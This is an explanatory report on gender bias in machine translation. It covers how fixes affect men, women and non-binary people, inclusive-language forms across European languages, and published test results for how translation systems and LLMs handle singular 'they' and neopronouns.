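Fleisig and Fellbaum also tested a version of their adversarial training that recorded only which pronouns occurred in a sentence. In German, this version left a gap of 10 points between men and women, compared with 2.4 for the version that used a scale from "he" to "she". But its gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical jobs was only 0.8 points, compared with 7.3 for the scale version. A developer who looked only at the gap between men and women would therefore choose the version that was less even-handed towards people in jobs unexpected for their gender, such as male nurses.

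The masculine form of a job title can differ in meaning from the feminine. Sczesny and colleagues note that the Polish "sekretarka" is a female personal assistant, while the masculine "sekretarz" can also be a high government official. A translation that calls a male assistant "sekretarz" might therefore get his gender right but imply that he is a government official.

There is some evidence of how such errors feel, although it comes from image search. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they would feel about various errors, on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 0.25 points worse than errors that broke one, while men rated errors that broke a stereotype 0.34 points worse.

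The men reacted mainly to errors involving clothing and cosmetics, such as software wrongly detecting lipstick in a photograph of a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reaction may reflect a perceived threat to masculinity, or hostility towards transgender people, and argue that designers should give it less weight in that case. A male nurse's complaint about "la enfermera" is still valid because the translation gets his gender wrong, but developers can't use reported discomfort alone to decide which errors to fix first.

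### People whose jobs match the stereotype

Translations already use the right gendered form for male engineers most of the time, so reducing stereotypes would help these men little and could introduce errors. In the Italian tests by Manna and colleagues, for example, instruction tuning greatly improved accuracy for women but made some previously correct translations for men wrong.

The stereotype that a job is female can protect women in that job from the masculine default. A system that links nursing with women will usually translate a female nurse correctly. If developers weaken that link but leave the masculine default as it is, the system will translate more female nurses as men. The stereotype offers little protection to some other women, such as female secretaries in France. Most systems in the GRAPE tests usually used masculine forms for them, so they would benefit from a weaker masculine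 default even though their job fits the stereotype.

### Readers who form beliefs about jobs

In 2011, Jane Stout and Nilanjana Dasgupta studied how masculine wording affects readers by asking 164 US students to imagine applying for a job. The job description used either "he" and "guys" or "he or she" and "employees". Both men and women found the masculine version more sexist, but only women expected to feel excluded at work.

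The study was small, so *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women's anticipated ostracism* (Rosenberger and Claypool, 2023) repeated it with 176 women and preregistered its predictions. Women who read the masculine version more strongly expected colleagues to ignore or exclude them (5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.3 for the other version) and were less motivated (3.6 compared with 4.7). Generic "he" is now rare in English, so some participants may have guessed the study's purpose and answered accordingly.

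Masculine job titles also affect whom people think of. In *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024), twelve laboratories asked 2,697 German speakers to name celebrities such as politicians, singers and athletes. Participants could name up to 12 people in the four categories taken from an earlier study. On average, they named 2.5 women when the question used masculine nouns and 3.6 when it used both feminine and masculine forms. The effect appeared in all the laboratories.

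Results for teenagers are less consistent. An earlier experiment, *Warm-hearted businessmen, competitive housewives?*, concluded that masculine-only job titles gave adolescents a narrower view of occupations. In *Can gender-fair language modify vocational representations?*, Sato, Pittet and colleagues (2026) followed it up with two experiments on French speakers aged 12 to 17, comparing masculine titles with paired ones such as "mécaniciennes et mécaniciens" (women and men mechanics). The pairs did not make the teenagers' views more inclusive, and the stereotype attached to the job mattered more than the form of the title, especially for girls. Sato and colleagues provided a written description of each job, whereas the earlier participants heard only its name. Readers who know more about a job may rely less on the form of its title.

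Outside the laboratory, gender-inclusive job titles seem to have a small effect on who views an advertisement. Hetjens and Hartmann (2024), in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, analysed 256,934 advertisements with almost 48 million views on the German recruitment site StepStone. Most titles were masculine nouns followed by "(m/w/d)", meaning that men, women and people of "diverse" gender could apply. After allowing for job sector, the odds that a view came from a woman were about 23% higher for titles with a feminine ending after a symbol, such as "Lehrer:in" (teacher), but only about 8% higher for titles with an asterisk and no feminine ending. These are correlations, and employers may choose inclusive titles for jobs that already attract more women.

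None of these studies used machine translations. They mostly compared ways of referring to any employee or to a whole group, whereas a gender-aware fix often changes the form used for one particular person. A patient who reads "la cirujana" learns that Ana is a woman, which is different from reading that the hospital wants to hire "cirujanas y cirujanos". The psychological evidence therefore makes it plausible that gender-aware fixes affect readers, particularly readers of machine-translated job advertisements, but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

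Experiments with other software have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues showed 600 people image-search pages with errors that reinforced a stereotype, broke one or did neither. They found no measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. But in a separate test, women rated the stereotypical errors about one point more harmful than neutral ones on a ten-point scale. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Guilbeault and colleagues in which searching for images of occupations increased bias in people's beliefs and hiring preferences.

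Bias can also pass from software into what people write. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, had 123 students write a career plan for a fictional graduate. Among students using an LLM instructed to follow stereotypes, 71% recommended a job that matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender, compared with 45% of those using no AI and 39% of those using a neutrally instructed LLM. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. No student in either LLM group reported noticing anything unusual. A translation system doesn't normally give career advice, so its influence is likely to be weaker.

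### How an average can hide a group

A large improvement can bring no benefit to one group. In a hypothetical test of 300 sentences, each sentence makes clear how to refer to the person it describes. The non-binary people in the test accept neither masculine nor feminine forms, but the system can produce only those two.

| Group | Correct before the fix | Correct after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 100 women in male-typed jobs | 40 | 90 |
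| 100 men in female-typed jobs | 70 | 90 |
| 100 non-binary people | 0 | 0 |
| First two groups together | 110 of 200 (55%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| All three groups together | 110 of 300 (36.7%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |

A developer who tests only the first two groups will correctly report that the score rose from 55% to 90% and that the gap between men and women closed. Adding the third group lowers the final score to 60%, but the overall score still rises by 23 points, even though the system gets every non-binary person wrong both before and after.

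By some measures, non-binary people's relative position gets worse after the fix. The gap between them and women grows from 40 points to 90, and their share of all errors rises from 53% (100 of 190) to 83% (100 of 120).

Groups of equal size also make the problem easier to see than it would be in ordinary text. If the test had only two non-binary people, the score would be 180 of 202, or 89%, compared with 90% without them. Developers therefore need to report a separate score for each group, because an overall average won't reliably reveal a group that scores zero.

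### Can non-binary people gain indirectly?

A non-binary engineer could still benefit if fewer people assumed that engineers are men. Readers who stop treating a job title as evidence of gender may be more willing to wait for the person's own pronouns. Developers who stop their system from guessing gender have to decide what it should do instead. It could ask the user or leave the gender open, and either option would help people for whom the guess was always wrong.

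Some research suggests that women and non-binary people can benefit from the same wording. In a second experiment, Stout and Dasgupta found that neutral terms such as "employee" worked as well for women as "he or she". Brohmer and colleagues tested the German gender star, an asterisk before the feminine ending that is meant to include non-binary people. Participants named about 56% more women with it than with the masculine form. *The Influence of the Gender Asterisk ("Gendersternchen") on Comprehensibility and Interest* describes an experiment in which new pronouns such as the Swedish "hen" gave people a more balanced picture of gender than masculine forms did. But all of these benefits came from wording that goes beyond masculine and feminine forms, while most gender-aware fixes only improve the choice between the two.

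Such a fix could even entrench the exclusion of non-binary people, whether or not an interface displays two labelled options. Training on matched sentences with "he" and "she" teaches a model to choose more decisively between two forms that are both wrong for a person who accepts neither. High scores on a two-gender test may also lead developers to think they have finished.

Researchers have tested only a small part of this second argument, namely how models translate "they". In the November 2026 tests by Manna and colleagues, TowerPlus and GemmaX2 both followed "he" and "she" better than Gemma 2, the model they were built from. But TowerPlus used the masculine for "they" more often than Gemma 2 did, and GemmaX2 used it less often, so a model can get better at following "he" and "she" while its masculine default becomes either stronger or weaker. The tests used "they" for people whose gender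 was unspecified, not for people known to be non-binary, so the results are only indirect evidence of exclusion.

None of these studies tested the effects on non-binary people. Brohmer and colleagues counted how many women their participants named, Hetjens and Hartmann left out the few users registered as non-binary, and Wang and colleagues recruited only men and women. Rosenberger and Claypool call for research on whether "he or she" makes non-binary readers feel excluded. To test the indirect gain, researchers could show people a system's translations from before and after a two-gender fix, then measure whether readers make fewer assumptions about a non-binary person after the fix and whether non-binary readers feel more or less included.

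The argument that two-gender fixes entrench the gender binary has slightly more support than the argument for an indirect gain, because these fixes still offer no non-binary form. But their claimed effect on attitudes is as speculative as the indirect gain. Developers shouldn't count either effect when they report who benefits from a fix.

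## Why do languages with masculine and feminine forms leave non-binary people without one?

Most gender-aware fixes offer two options partly because the target language has only two. The traditional grammar of French, Spanish and Italian has only masculine and feminine forms for people. Speakers have created new forms, but none has become standard, and language academies, governments and many ordinary speakers reject them. Developers can train a translation system to use a new word ending, but that won't settle which ending people should use.

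### Why a new pronoun is not enough

*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) distinguishes two functions of gender in French. Under *principle A*, gender holds a sentence together by making the words that go with a noun agree with it. Under *principle B*, it also conveys the gender of the person a noun describes. "La table" (the table) is feminine only in the first sense, while "l'infirmière" (the female nurse) is feminine in both.

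Principle A does not apply in English, and principle B rarely does. In "the professional nurse has come", every word stays the same whatever the nurse's gender, so a speaker who replaces "she" with singular "they" doesn't have to change the nouns or adjectives. English lacks a standard neutral word for a few pairs, such as "aunt" and "uncle", for which some people use the new word "entle".

In French, both principles apply at once, so a person's gender can show up all over a sentence. Take "The dietitian is known for their work, and they teach at the hospital", adapted from an example in *FairTranslate*. In the masculine, it is "Le diététicien est reconnu pour son travail, et il enseigne à l'hôpital." Four words depend on the dietitian's gender:

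| Version | Article | Noun | Participle | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | le | diététicien | reconnu | il |
| Feminine | la | diététicienne | reconnue | elle |
| Inclusive | lea | diététicien.ne | reconnu.e | iel |

The inclusive French sentence is "Lea diététicien.ne est reconnu.e pour son travail, et iel enseigne à l'hôpital." "Lea" merges "le" and "la", "iel" merges "il" and "elle", and the full stops inside words join a masculine form to a feminine ending. If a translator changed only the pronoun, the article, noun and participle would still describe a man.

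"His work", "her work" and singular "their work" all become "son travail" in French, because French possessives agree with the thing possessed, not its owner. If "their" is the only clue to the person's gender in the English sentence, the translation has to express it through other words, such as the article and the noun.

In *Cuando el lenguaje excluye*, the linguist and translator López (2020) describes a Spanish translation that left out non-binary readers. The English version of an online children's book based on the cartoon *Steven Universe* asked readers what they liked to be called, and offered "he/him", "she/her" and "they/them". The Spanish version asked which pronoun they identified with, and offered only "él" and "ella". López points out that asking about pronouns copies an English concern, since the main difficulty in Spanish is word endings. The Spanish version used the child's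 chosen pronoun only once, and elsewhere used the masculine "juntos" (together) whatever the child had chosen.

The same book used the masculine "no binario" for non-binary children. In Italian, too, a non-binary person has to choose between the masculine "non-binario" and the feminine "non-binaria" unless they use a new spelling such as "non-binariə", as MultiLingual's *Women in Localization to Open New Chapters in 2024* explains.

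Spanish speakers also mark gender when they talk about themselves, which English speakers seldom do. López discusses Theo, a trans character in the Netflix series *Chilling Adventures of Sabrina*, who eventually asks his friends to refer to him in the masculine. Until then, his English lines do not mark his gender. In all four official Spanish versions, he describes himself in the feminine, so Spanish-speaking viewers miss most of the hints that English-speaking viewers get.

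### Why a neuter does not solve the problem

German has a third gender, the neuter, but it does not provide a third set of words for people. *INCLUSIFY* (2022) explains that when a noun for a person has a gendered ending, its grammatical gender matches the person's assumed gender. A teacher is "der Lehrer" (masculine) or "die Lehrerin" (feminine), with no neuter counterpart.

Some neuter nouns do refer to people, such as "das Mitglied" (the member) and "das Mädchen" (the girl). The neuter belongs to the word and doesn't indicate anything about the person, so it works only under principle A. The neuter pronoun, "es", is also the ordinary word for "it".

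Spanish has a few neuter words as well, and one of them shows the risk. In the television series *Good Omens*, someone introduces a non-binary character with the words "This is Pollution". López compares the four official Spanish versions:

- "Ella es Polución" makes the character a woman.
- "Este es Polución" makes the character a man.
- "Esto es Polución" uses the neuter "esto", which normally refers to things, and so treats the character as an object.
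- "He aquí a Polución" ("Behold Pollution") does not mark gender.

Several German proposals add a fourth gender and leave the neuter as it is. *Translating non-binary coming-out reports*, by Lardelli and Gromann, includes one from 2008. In standard German, a young man is "ein junger Mann", a young woman "eine junge Frau" and a young animal "ein junges Tier". Under the proposal, a young person who rejects the gender binary is "einin jungin Lim", with a new article, adjective ending and noun.

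A neuter is acceptable in some languages. Lardelli and Gromann describe research on Polish translations of television series that recommends either neuter forms or a new "-u" ending for non-binary characters. Whether a neuter sounds respectful therefore depends on both the grammar and how speakers use it.

### Avoiding gender or creating a form

López divides speakers' solutions into two types. *Indirect non-binary language* uses existing words and avoids marking anyone's gender, while *direct non-binary language* uses new, visible forms.

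| | Usual masculine | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They are surprised" (one person) | está sorprendido | le ha sorprendido ("it has surprised them") | está sorprendide |
| "Argentinians" | los argentinos | las personas argentinas ("Argentinian people") | les argentines |

"Las personas argentinas" is feminine only because the noun "persona" is feminine, whoever it refers to. Indirect language often uses a noun like this, so that the other words agree with it and not with anyone's gender. It can also use adjectives that don't mark gender, such as "felices" instead of "contentos" (both mean "happy").

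A writer can form direct language in Spanish by replacing each feminine "-a" in a feminine sentence with "-e" or "-x". "Mi amiga es escritora" (my friend is a writer) becomes "mi amigue es escritore" or "mi amigx es escritorx". In *Ti, eu, ele e a linguaxe non binaria na tradución*, López and Míguez Bóveda (2021) recommend starting from the feminine because masculine words such as "señor" often have no gendered ending to replace. The method is harder to apply to some nouns, such as the words for "prince" and "daughter-in-law".

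In 1976, Álvaro García Meseguer proposed the "-e" ending in the magazine *Cambio16* as a common form for men and women, so that a speaker could greet an audience with "querides amigues" (dear friends). He later changed his mind about whether the generic masculine was sexist, but non-binary speakers have since taken up the ending.

Direct language makes it obvious that the writer is including non-binary people, while readers often don't notice indirect language. López considers indirect language fully inclusive for mixed groups and useful when someone's gender is unknown. But if a person has said which forms they use, repeatedly avoiding those forms can seem to deny their identity.

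Sometimes only direct language will work. In the sitcom *One Day at a Time*, one character uses "they" and another uses "ze". The joke in the line "He, she, they, and ze will all meet up" depends on telling the pronouns apart, so a translation without pronouns would have lost it. For the Spanish dub, the translator Javier Pérez Alarcón wrote "Él, ella, elle y elli".

The table below gives examples in six languages. The first five are words for a teacher or teaching staff. The Polish example is the verb "did", because Polish also marks gender on past-tense verbs.

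| Language | Masculine / feminine | Indirect | Direct | Pronouns for a non-binary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | enseignant / enseignante | corps enseignant | enseignant.e | iel, al, ul |
| Spanish | profesor / profesora | profesorado | profesore, profesorx | elle |
| Italian | maestro / maestra | corpo docente | maestrə, maestr* | ləi |
| German | Lehrer / Lehrerin | Lehrkraft | Lehrer*in, Lehrere | xier, hen, dey |
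| Portuguese | professor / professora | corpo docente | professore | elu |
| Polish | zrobił / zrobiła | osoba zrobiła ("the person did") | zrobiłu, or the existing neuter zrobiło | onu, ono |

### Many forms and no standard

These are only some of the forms in use. French writers also use "enseignant/e", "enseignant-e" and "enseignantE", a variety that one researcher has called a "graphic tumult". Jourdan and colleagues had to choose one set of forms for their test, but they also published a dictionary of alternatives so that a translation with "ul" instead of "iel" could still count as correct. Lardelli and Gromann list 11 options for a German pronoun alone, including the English "they".

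Human writers have not settled on a solution either. Lardelli and Gromann examined 41 German-language and 48 Italian-language news articles about the singer Demi Lovato, who had come out as non-binary. The journalists knew Lovato was non-binary, yet 49% of the German articles and 71% of the Italian ones misgendered the singer at least once.

Lovato had also written about being "proud", an adjective that usually marks gender in Italian. Of the 15 Italian articles that translated it, seven rephrased the sentence with an adverb, six used an asterisk and two used the schwa ("ə"). Some articles mistranslated "they" as the plural "loro", which later led an Italian comedian to mock Lovato.

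Lardelli and Gromann suggest that many writers don't know the options or fail to recognise singular "they". They add that the Italian debate has mostly been about including women. A standard form could help writers who don't know the options, since they would have only one set of endings to learn.

Even a standard form would not suit everyone. In a Croatian study that Lardelli and Gromann describe, three non-binary people often used the forms for their sex assigned at birth, switched between masculine and feminine, used a masculine plural pronoun, or avoided gendered forms. A translator needs to follow a person's stated preference, whichever form it is.

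Dev and colleagues caution that the word "non-binary" does not suit everyone either, because it is a Western category. The muxes of Oaxaca, for example, have their own name for themselves. Calling a muxe "una persona no binaria" in a Spanish translation replaces a local category with a foreign one, and could itself be a form of erasure, unless that person also uses the term.

### Are the new forms legitimate?

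The Real Academia Española (RAE), which publishes the best-known dictionary of Spanish, rejects the "-e" ending. According to ensegundos.do (2020), the RAE told a Twitter user who asked about "chiques" and "todes" that the ending was alien to Spanish word formation, and unnecessary because the masculine "chicos" already included everyone.

The claim that a neutral form is unnecessary works only for groups and unspecified people. In its 2020 report on the Spanish constitution, the RAE defended the masculine for referring to "hombres y mujeres" (men and women) when the context makes this clear. López and Míguez Bóveda reply that a particular non-binary person is neither a mixed group nor an unspecified person. López adds that nobody would describe two named women as "dos científicos españoles" (two Spanish scientists, masculine). Someone can therefore fully accept the generic masculine and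 still agree that masculine forms are wrong for a known person who doesn't use them.

The claim that "-e" is alien to Spanish is partly right. López and Míguez Bóveda point out that some Spanish words already have a neutral "-e", such as "intérprete" (interpreter). But in standard Spanish, its articles and adjectives are still masculine or feminine, so a third pattern of agreement is new. *Español 2G y español 3G* (Menegotto, 2020) analyses the Spanish of people who use this pattern as a variety with three genders instead of two, and so treats the pattern as systematic rather than mistaken.

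The RAE is more open to new words for women. The introduction to its *Informe de la Real Academia Española sobre el lenguaje inclusivo* accepts new feminine job titles if they are well formed according to the system of the language. This condition is based on a system with two genders, so a new feminine title can meet it but a third gender cannot.

In 2020, the RAE briefly listed the pronoun "elle" in its online observatory of new words. As El Cronista reported, the entry described it as a pronoun "not in general use" for people who may not identify with either traditional gender, and the RAE stressed that listing a word did not mean accepting it. Arroyo Bertaño (2024) still saw the entry as symbolically important because a conservative institution had recognised that the usage existed. The RAE withdrew the entry, citing confusion over whether it had approved the word.

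In France, the dispute began over how the language treats women. In 2017, a primary-school textbook adopted some of the conventions of "inclusive writing", which aims to make French less sexist. The Académie française, the French language academy, responded by unanimously declaring that this "aberration" put the language in "mortal peril". According to a deputy's question to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the education minister banned inclusive writing in schools in 2021, and a court in Grenoble annulled the statutes of a university language service in 2023 because they used it.

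The government had already banned it from official texts in November 2017. In the same instruction, as Mines Paris notes, the government insisted on feminine job titles. According to a later French Sénat report, even the Académie now fully accepts such titles. Authorities in Spain and France have therefore allowed changes that help women but rejected ones that would give non-binary people a form.

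Ballast's *Que l'Académie tienne sa langue, pas la nôtre* (2017) objected that the Académie had no linguist among its members, and 314 teachers signed a manifesto calling for changes in how schools teach grammar. The lack of a linguist weakens the Académie's claim to expertise, but it does not show that the new spellings work well. Under the official bans, a French public body might still be unable to publish "diététicien.ne", even if a translation system produced it.

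Ordinary speakers also oppose non-binary language. *Estrategias discursivas en contra del lenguaje inclusivo de género no-binario en X* (Canale Fazzini, 2025) analysed 8,316 posts to study how people argued against it in Uruguay between 2018 and 2024. Indirect language attracts less hostility because it follows the existing rules. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) reports that several institutions, including universities and the EU, endorse indirect language.

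### Are they readable?

The Académie also complained of a confusion "bordering on illegibility". SOS Éducation, a French campaign group, argues that children learn to read by analysing words from their roots, and that inclusive spellings that keep changing make this harder. Other critics worry about people with dyslexia and blind people who use screen readers.

These concerns are reasonable, but there is too little evidence to say how much difficulty, if any, the forms cause readers. Lardelli and Gromann call for studies of how readable and comprehensible the forms are, including for people who use screen readers, people with dyslexia and language learners.

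The difficulty probably also depends on the form. According to Lardelli and Gromann, schwa is the only one of the common Italian symbols and letters that people can pronounce, which is one reason for its growing popularity. German speakers pronounce the gender star as a short pause. López and Míguez Bóveda give four Spanish pronunciations of "traductorx" (translator), but say that "-x" is mainly a written form and is meant to be strange so that readers think.

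A screen reader may have trouble reading "amig*" or "diététicien.ne", but "amigue" uses only ordinary letters and follows an ordinary Spanish pattern. The objection about screen readers is therefore much weaker against "-e" than against symbols, and it does not apply to indirect language, which uses only existing words.

Writers can also combine the two types. In the inclusive sentence about the dietitian, 4 of the 12 words have new forms, and two of those contain a full stop. A writer could instead say "Iel enseigne la diététique à l'hôpital, où tout le monde connaît son travail" (They teach dietetics at the hospital, where everyone knows their work). "Iel" is the only new word here, and it still shows that the person is neither "il" nor "elle".

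## What do translation systems do with text about non-binary people?

In published tests, translation systems often translated singular "they" with masculine, feminine or plural forms, and left newer pronouns such as "xe" untranslated. The lack of a standard non-binary form in languages such as French explains only some of these errors, since systems have made similar ones when translating into English and Bengali, which both have a suitable pronoun.

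### How the translations go wrong

Most of the examples below come from two studies. *What about em?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial translation software. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) tested ChatGPT. The Italian translation is invented.

| Failure | Source | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
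| "They" becomes masculine or feminine | "… and gave them flowers" ("them" is one guard) | German: "… und schenkte ihm Blumen" | The guard becomes "him" |
| "They" becomes plural | "They are a doctor" | Bengali: a pronoun for several people | Several people are one doctor |
| The system copies a neopronoun | "… so vam was happy" | German: "… und Vam war zufrieden" | "Vam" looks like someone's name |
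| The system takes a neopronoun for another word | "Olivia found eir ring" | German: "… einen Eir-Ring" | "Eir" looks like a type of ring |
| The system drops a neopronoun | "… so xe was sad" | Italian: "… quindi era triste" | The sentence has no pronoun |
| A genderless pronoun becomes "he" or "she" | Danish "hen" | English "he" | A neutral pronoun becomes masculine |

"Eir" is the possessive form of the neopronoun "ey", and "vam" is a *nounself* pronoun, one that its users derived from a noun.

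Some of these outcomes are worse than others. Dropping the pronoun does no harm in the Italian sentence, because "triste" (sad) is the same for everyone, but many other adjectives would have forced the system to choose a gender. A person may also want their pronoun copied. Errors can combine, as when a French translation turns one person's "they" into "ils", which makes the person both plural and masculine.

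### Why these errors happen

Newer pronouns are rare in the text that models learn from. Dev and colleagues counted words in the March 2021 English Wikipedia and found more than 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and 4.9 million of "they", but only 7,400 of "ze", 4,500 of "xe" and 2,900 of "ey". Even these counts overstate how often the newer pronouns appeared, because "Xe" was usually the name of an organisation and "ze" was usually a Polish word.

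Rare words also tend to be split into fragments. A common way of making tokens, *byte pair encoding*, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbours that occur together most often. "She" soon becomes one token, while "xem" may stay split into "x" and "em". Both fragments occur in many unrelated words, so the model gets little evidence that together they form a pronoun. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes this splitting as an obstacle for language models, though its experiments did not isolate the effect.

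"They", by contrast, is common, but most of its uses are plural. Dev and colleagues trained two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify a hidden pronoun as singular or plural. The first version was trained to distinguish "he" from plural "they", and the second to distinguish singular "they" from plural "they". On new sentences with plural "they", the first was right 83% of the time and the second 68%.

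In another of their tests, BERT was asked to fill the gap in sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. ___ was feeling sick." It supplied "he" after "his" in 86% of cases, "she" after "her" in 79% and "they" after "their" in 52%. It never supplied "xe" or "ze". The published template has "was" after the gap, which doesn't fit "they", so grammar may partly explain the lower figure for "they".

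The best LLMs now handle neopronouns far better in English. Tang and colleagues updated a 2023 test that gives a model a person's pronouns, such as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and asks it to complete a sentence about that person. Without worked examples, models in the original study got neopronouns right about 8% of the time. In July 2025, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored above 92% on each of eight neopronouns. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 1% and 70%, but it also scored only 21% on "he", so its difficulty was not specific to neopronouns. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its neopronoun scores rose to between 73% and 97%.

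This task is easier than translation because the prompt contains the answer, and the model only has to pick the right form from a list of five. A translation system has to recognise "xe" as a pronoun and then find an equivalent in another language, which may have several candidates or none.

### Commercial systems in 2023

Lauscher and colleagues tested Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL on 164 English sentences. Half of the sentence patterns came from WinoMT, and the researchers wrote the rest, such as "Olivia lost the game, so ___ was sad." They filled the gaps with "he", "she", "they", "xe", "ey", "vam", an emoji or the digit "0", since some people use emojis and numbers as pronouns. The systems translated the sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian, though DeepL did not offer Farsi. Native speakers judged the translations.

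The systems translated "he", "she" and "they" about 90% of the time. They copied "xe", "ey" and "vam" in roughly 58% of cases, the emoji in 68% and the digit in 74%. When they translated "xe" or "ey", they used a masculine or feminine pronoun 56% of the time.

Systems appear to have handled "they" better. When a system translated it with an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was neutral in 65% of cases. However, this figure excludes plural pronouns, and some of the neutral singular pronouns may be words such as the French "son", which never shows the owner's gender.

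An unfamiliar pronoun could also make the rest of the translation worse. In French, 95% of the translations with "he" or "she" were grammatical, compared with 80% of those with an emoji pronoun. In Italian, only half of the translations with "they" were grammatical. Across the languages, the share of translations that kept the full meaning, including the pronoun, was up to 47 percentage points lower for some neopronouns than for "he" and "she".

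A smaller test used 48 sentences translated from Danish into English. The systems translated the neutral pronoun "hen" as "he" about 72% of the time and never as "they". Since "they" is an obvious English equivalent, the lack of a neutral pronoun in the target language cannot explain this result.

Lauscher and colleagues also asked people, mostly through LGBTQIA+ groups, how software should treat their pronouns. The main survey had 44 participants, although the paper's introduction gives 49. The most popular choice was a pronoun in the target language that matched the person's identity, but others preferred to keep the original pronoun, avoid pronouns or see several options.

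The participants' own usage also varied. Some who used "they" in English gave only a gendered pronoun for their native language, such as the German "er" ("he"). German speakers translating "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" repeated Liam's name, left out the pronoun, wrote "die Person" ("the person") or used the neopronoun "dey".

The researchers recommend letting users choose how the software treats pronouns if they know what the person in the text prefers, and avoiding gendered forms if they don't. The error rates describe 2023 products and are now mainly of historical interest, but the disagreement among participants is a reason not to build one fixed approach into any system.

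### Languages with genderless pronouns

Bengali pronouns don't mark gender, so a translator can use an ordinary singular pronoun for singular "they". In 2023, Ghosh and Caliskan had ChatGPT translate 50 English sentences such as "They are a doctor" into Bengali, and repeated the test on ten days. Every translation used the plural pronoun instead, which is ungrammatical because the rest of the sentence still describes one person.

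When English sentences began with "he" or "she", ChatGPT used singular Bengali pronouns, which are all gender-neutral. It could therefore produce the right kind of pronoun for singular "they", but it seems to have failed to recognise that "they" was singular.

In the opposite direction, ChatGPT usually followed the occupational stereotypes described earlier. Ghosh and Caliskan tested the same 50 occupations in five more languages with gender-neutral pronouns, once each.

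| Source language | Occupations with "he" | Occupations with "she" | Occupations with "he/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Farsi | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

For the remaining four occupations in Bengali, the pronoun varied from day to day. "They" did not appear in translations from any of the six languages. None of the source sentences identified anyone as non-binary, but a Bengali text can refer to a non-binary person with the same pronoun as everyone else, and the English version presents them as a man or a woman.

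Zahraei and Emami tested translation systems on examples that mention a man and a woman and then use a genderless pronoun for one of them. One Turkish example means "Sally and Adam are rivals. He/she runs faster." In 1,593 of the 3,950 examples, nothing in the text determined which pronoun to use, but a stereotype could influence the choice. For these, Google Translate used "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. GPT-4 used "he" 60% of the time, "she" 22% and "they" 13%, but the researchers read "they" as referring to both people.

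Some systems left out whole clauses instead. In a separate set of examples, where the context did make clear who the pronoun referred to, one version of NLLB gave an incomplete translation about a third of the time.

Zahraei and Emami counted "one" as the correct neutral translation, as in "One runs faster." After they fine-tuned mBART on such examples, its use of neutral pronouns in the stereotype-prone test sentences rose from under 1% to 93%. Its scores for translating ordinary text fell slightly for all six source languages.

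This fix would do little for non-binary people. "One" makes sense only because the sentence has just mentioned two people, so "Alex is a doctor. One works at night" does not work in English. The researchers avoided "they", the pronoun many non-binary people use, because it can be plural. Their examples also always pair a man with a woman, so they test how a system handles uncertainty and include nobody who is identifiably non-binary.

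### Sentences that name an identity

In *Beyond Binary Gender*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined how translation systems handle text that names someone's identity. They prepared 3,116 English sentences about "the person", with Chinese translations by human experts. They replaced "the person" with 13 other terms, such as "man" and "genderqueer", and adjusted the pronouns and grammar to fit.

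Four models translated the sentences into Chinese. The researchers scored the results with COMET, software that estimates how well a translation matches the meaning of the source and of a human translation. The table gives average scores for some of the terms, based on the 538 sentences from sources such as news articles, books and films.

| Term in the sentence | Average COMET score |
|---|---|
| the person (with "they") | 82.5 |
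| man | 82.1 |
| woman | 81.3 |
| trans woman | 76.1 |
| genderqueer | 72.1 |
| cisgender | 69.8 |
| intersex | 69.2 |
| androgynous | 65.0 |

The sentences with "they" scored highest, so the pronoun was not the main problem. The models often left out the identity term. Supplying the correct Chinese term in the prompt raised the three LLMs' average score from 74.3 to 79.1, while appealing to fairness raised it only to 75.1.

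Rare vocabulary probably explains much of the gap. "Cisgender" scored lower than "genderqueer", even though it describes the majority of people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. Chen and colleagues grouped cisgender, gay and lesbian people with non-binary identities, so their overall comparison does not show how the models treat non-binary people in particular.

The test also covered words such as "cunning", which can mean clever or deceitful. In three of the four models, translations of these words shifted towards the negative meaning more often for this mixed group than for men and women. The combined difference reached 5 percentage points in Llama 2, and it disappeared when the prompt supplied the correct identity term. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the test used no neopronouns.

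### FairTranslate

Jourdan and colleagues tested whether LLMs would use inclusive French forms such as "iel" and "diététicien.ne". Their 62 occupations comprise 22 that are mostly done by men, 22 mostly by women and 18 with a more even balance, according to Belgian statistics. With help from GPT-4o and o1, the researchers wrote 13 French sentences for each occupation:

- five whose English version would contain no clue to the person's gender;
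- five with a clue near the job title, such as "his", "her" or "their";
- three longer texts in which the clue comes much later.

They made a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version of each sentence and translated them all into English. This produced 2,418 sentence pairs (62 × 13 × 3), of which 806 are inclusive.

Four openly available models, ranging from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, then translated the English back into French. With a plain request to translate, all four did best on the masculine versions and worst on the inclusive ones. These are the average scores:

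| Version | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 47.19 | 89.66 |
| Feminine | 44.16 | 88.56 |
| Inclusive | 38.35 | 85.80 |

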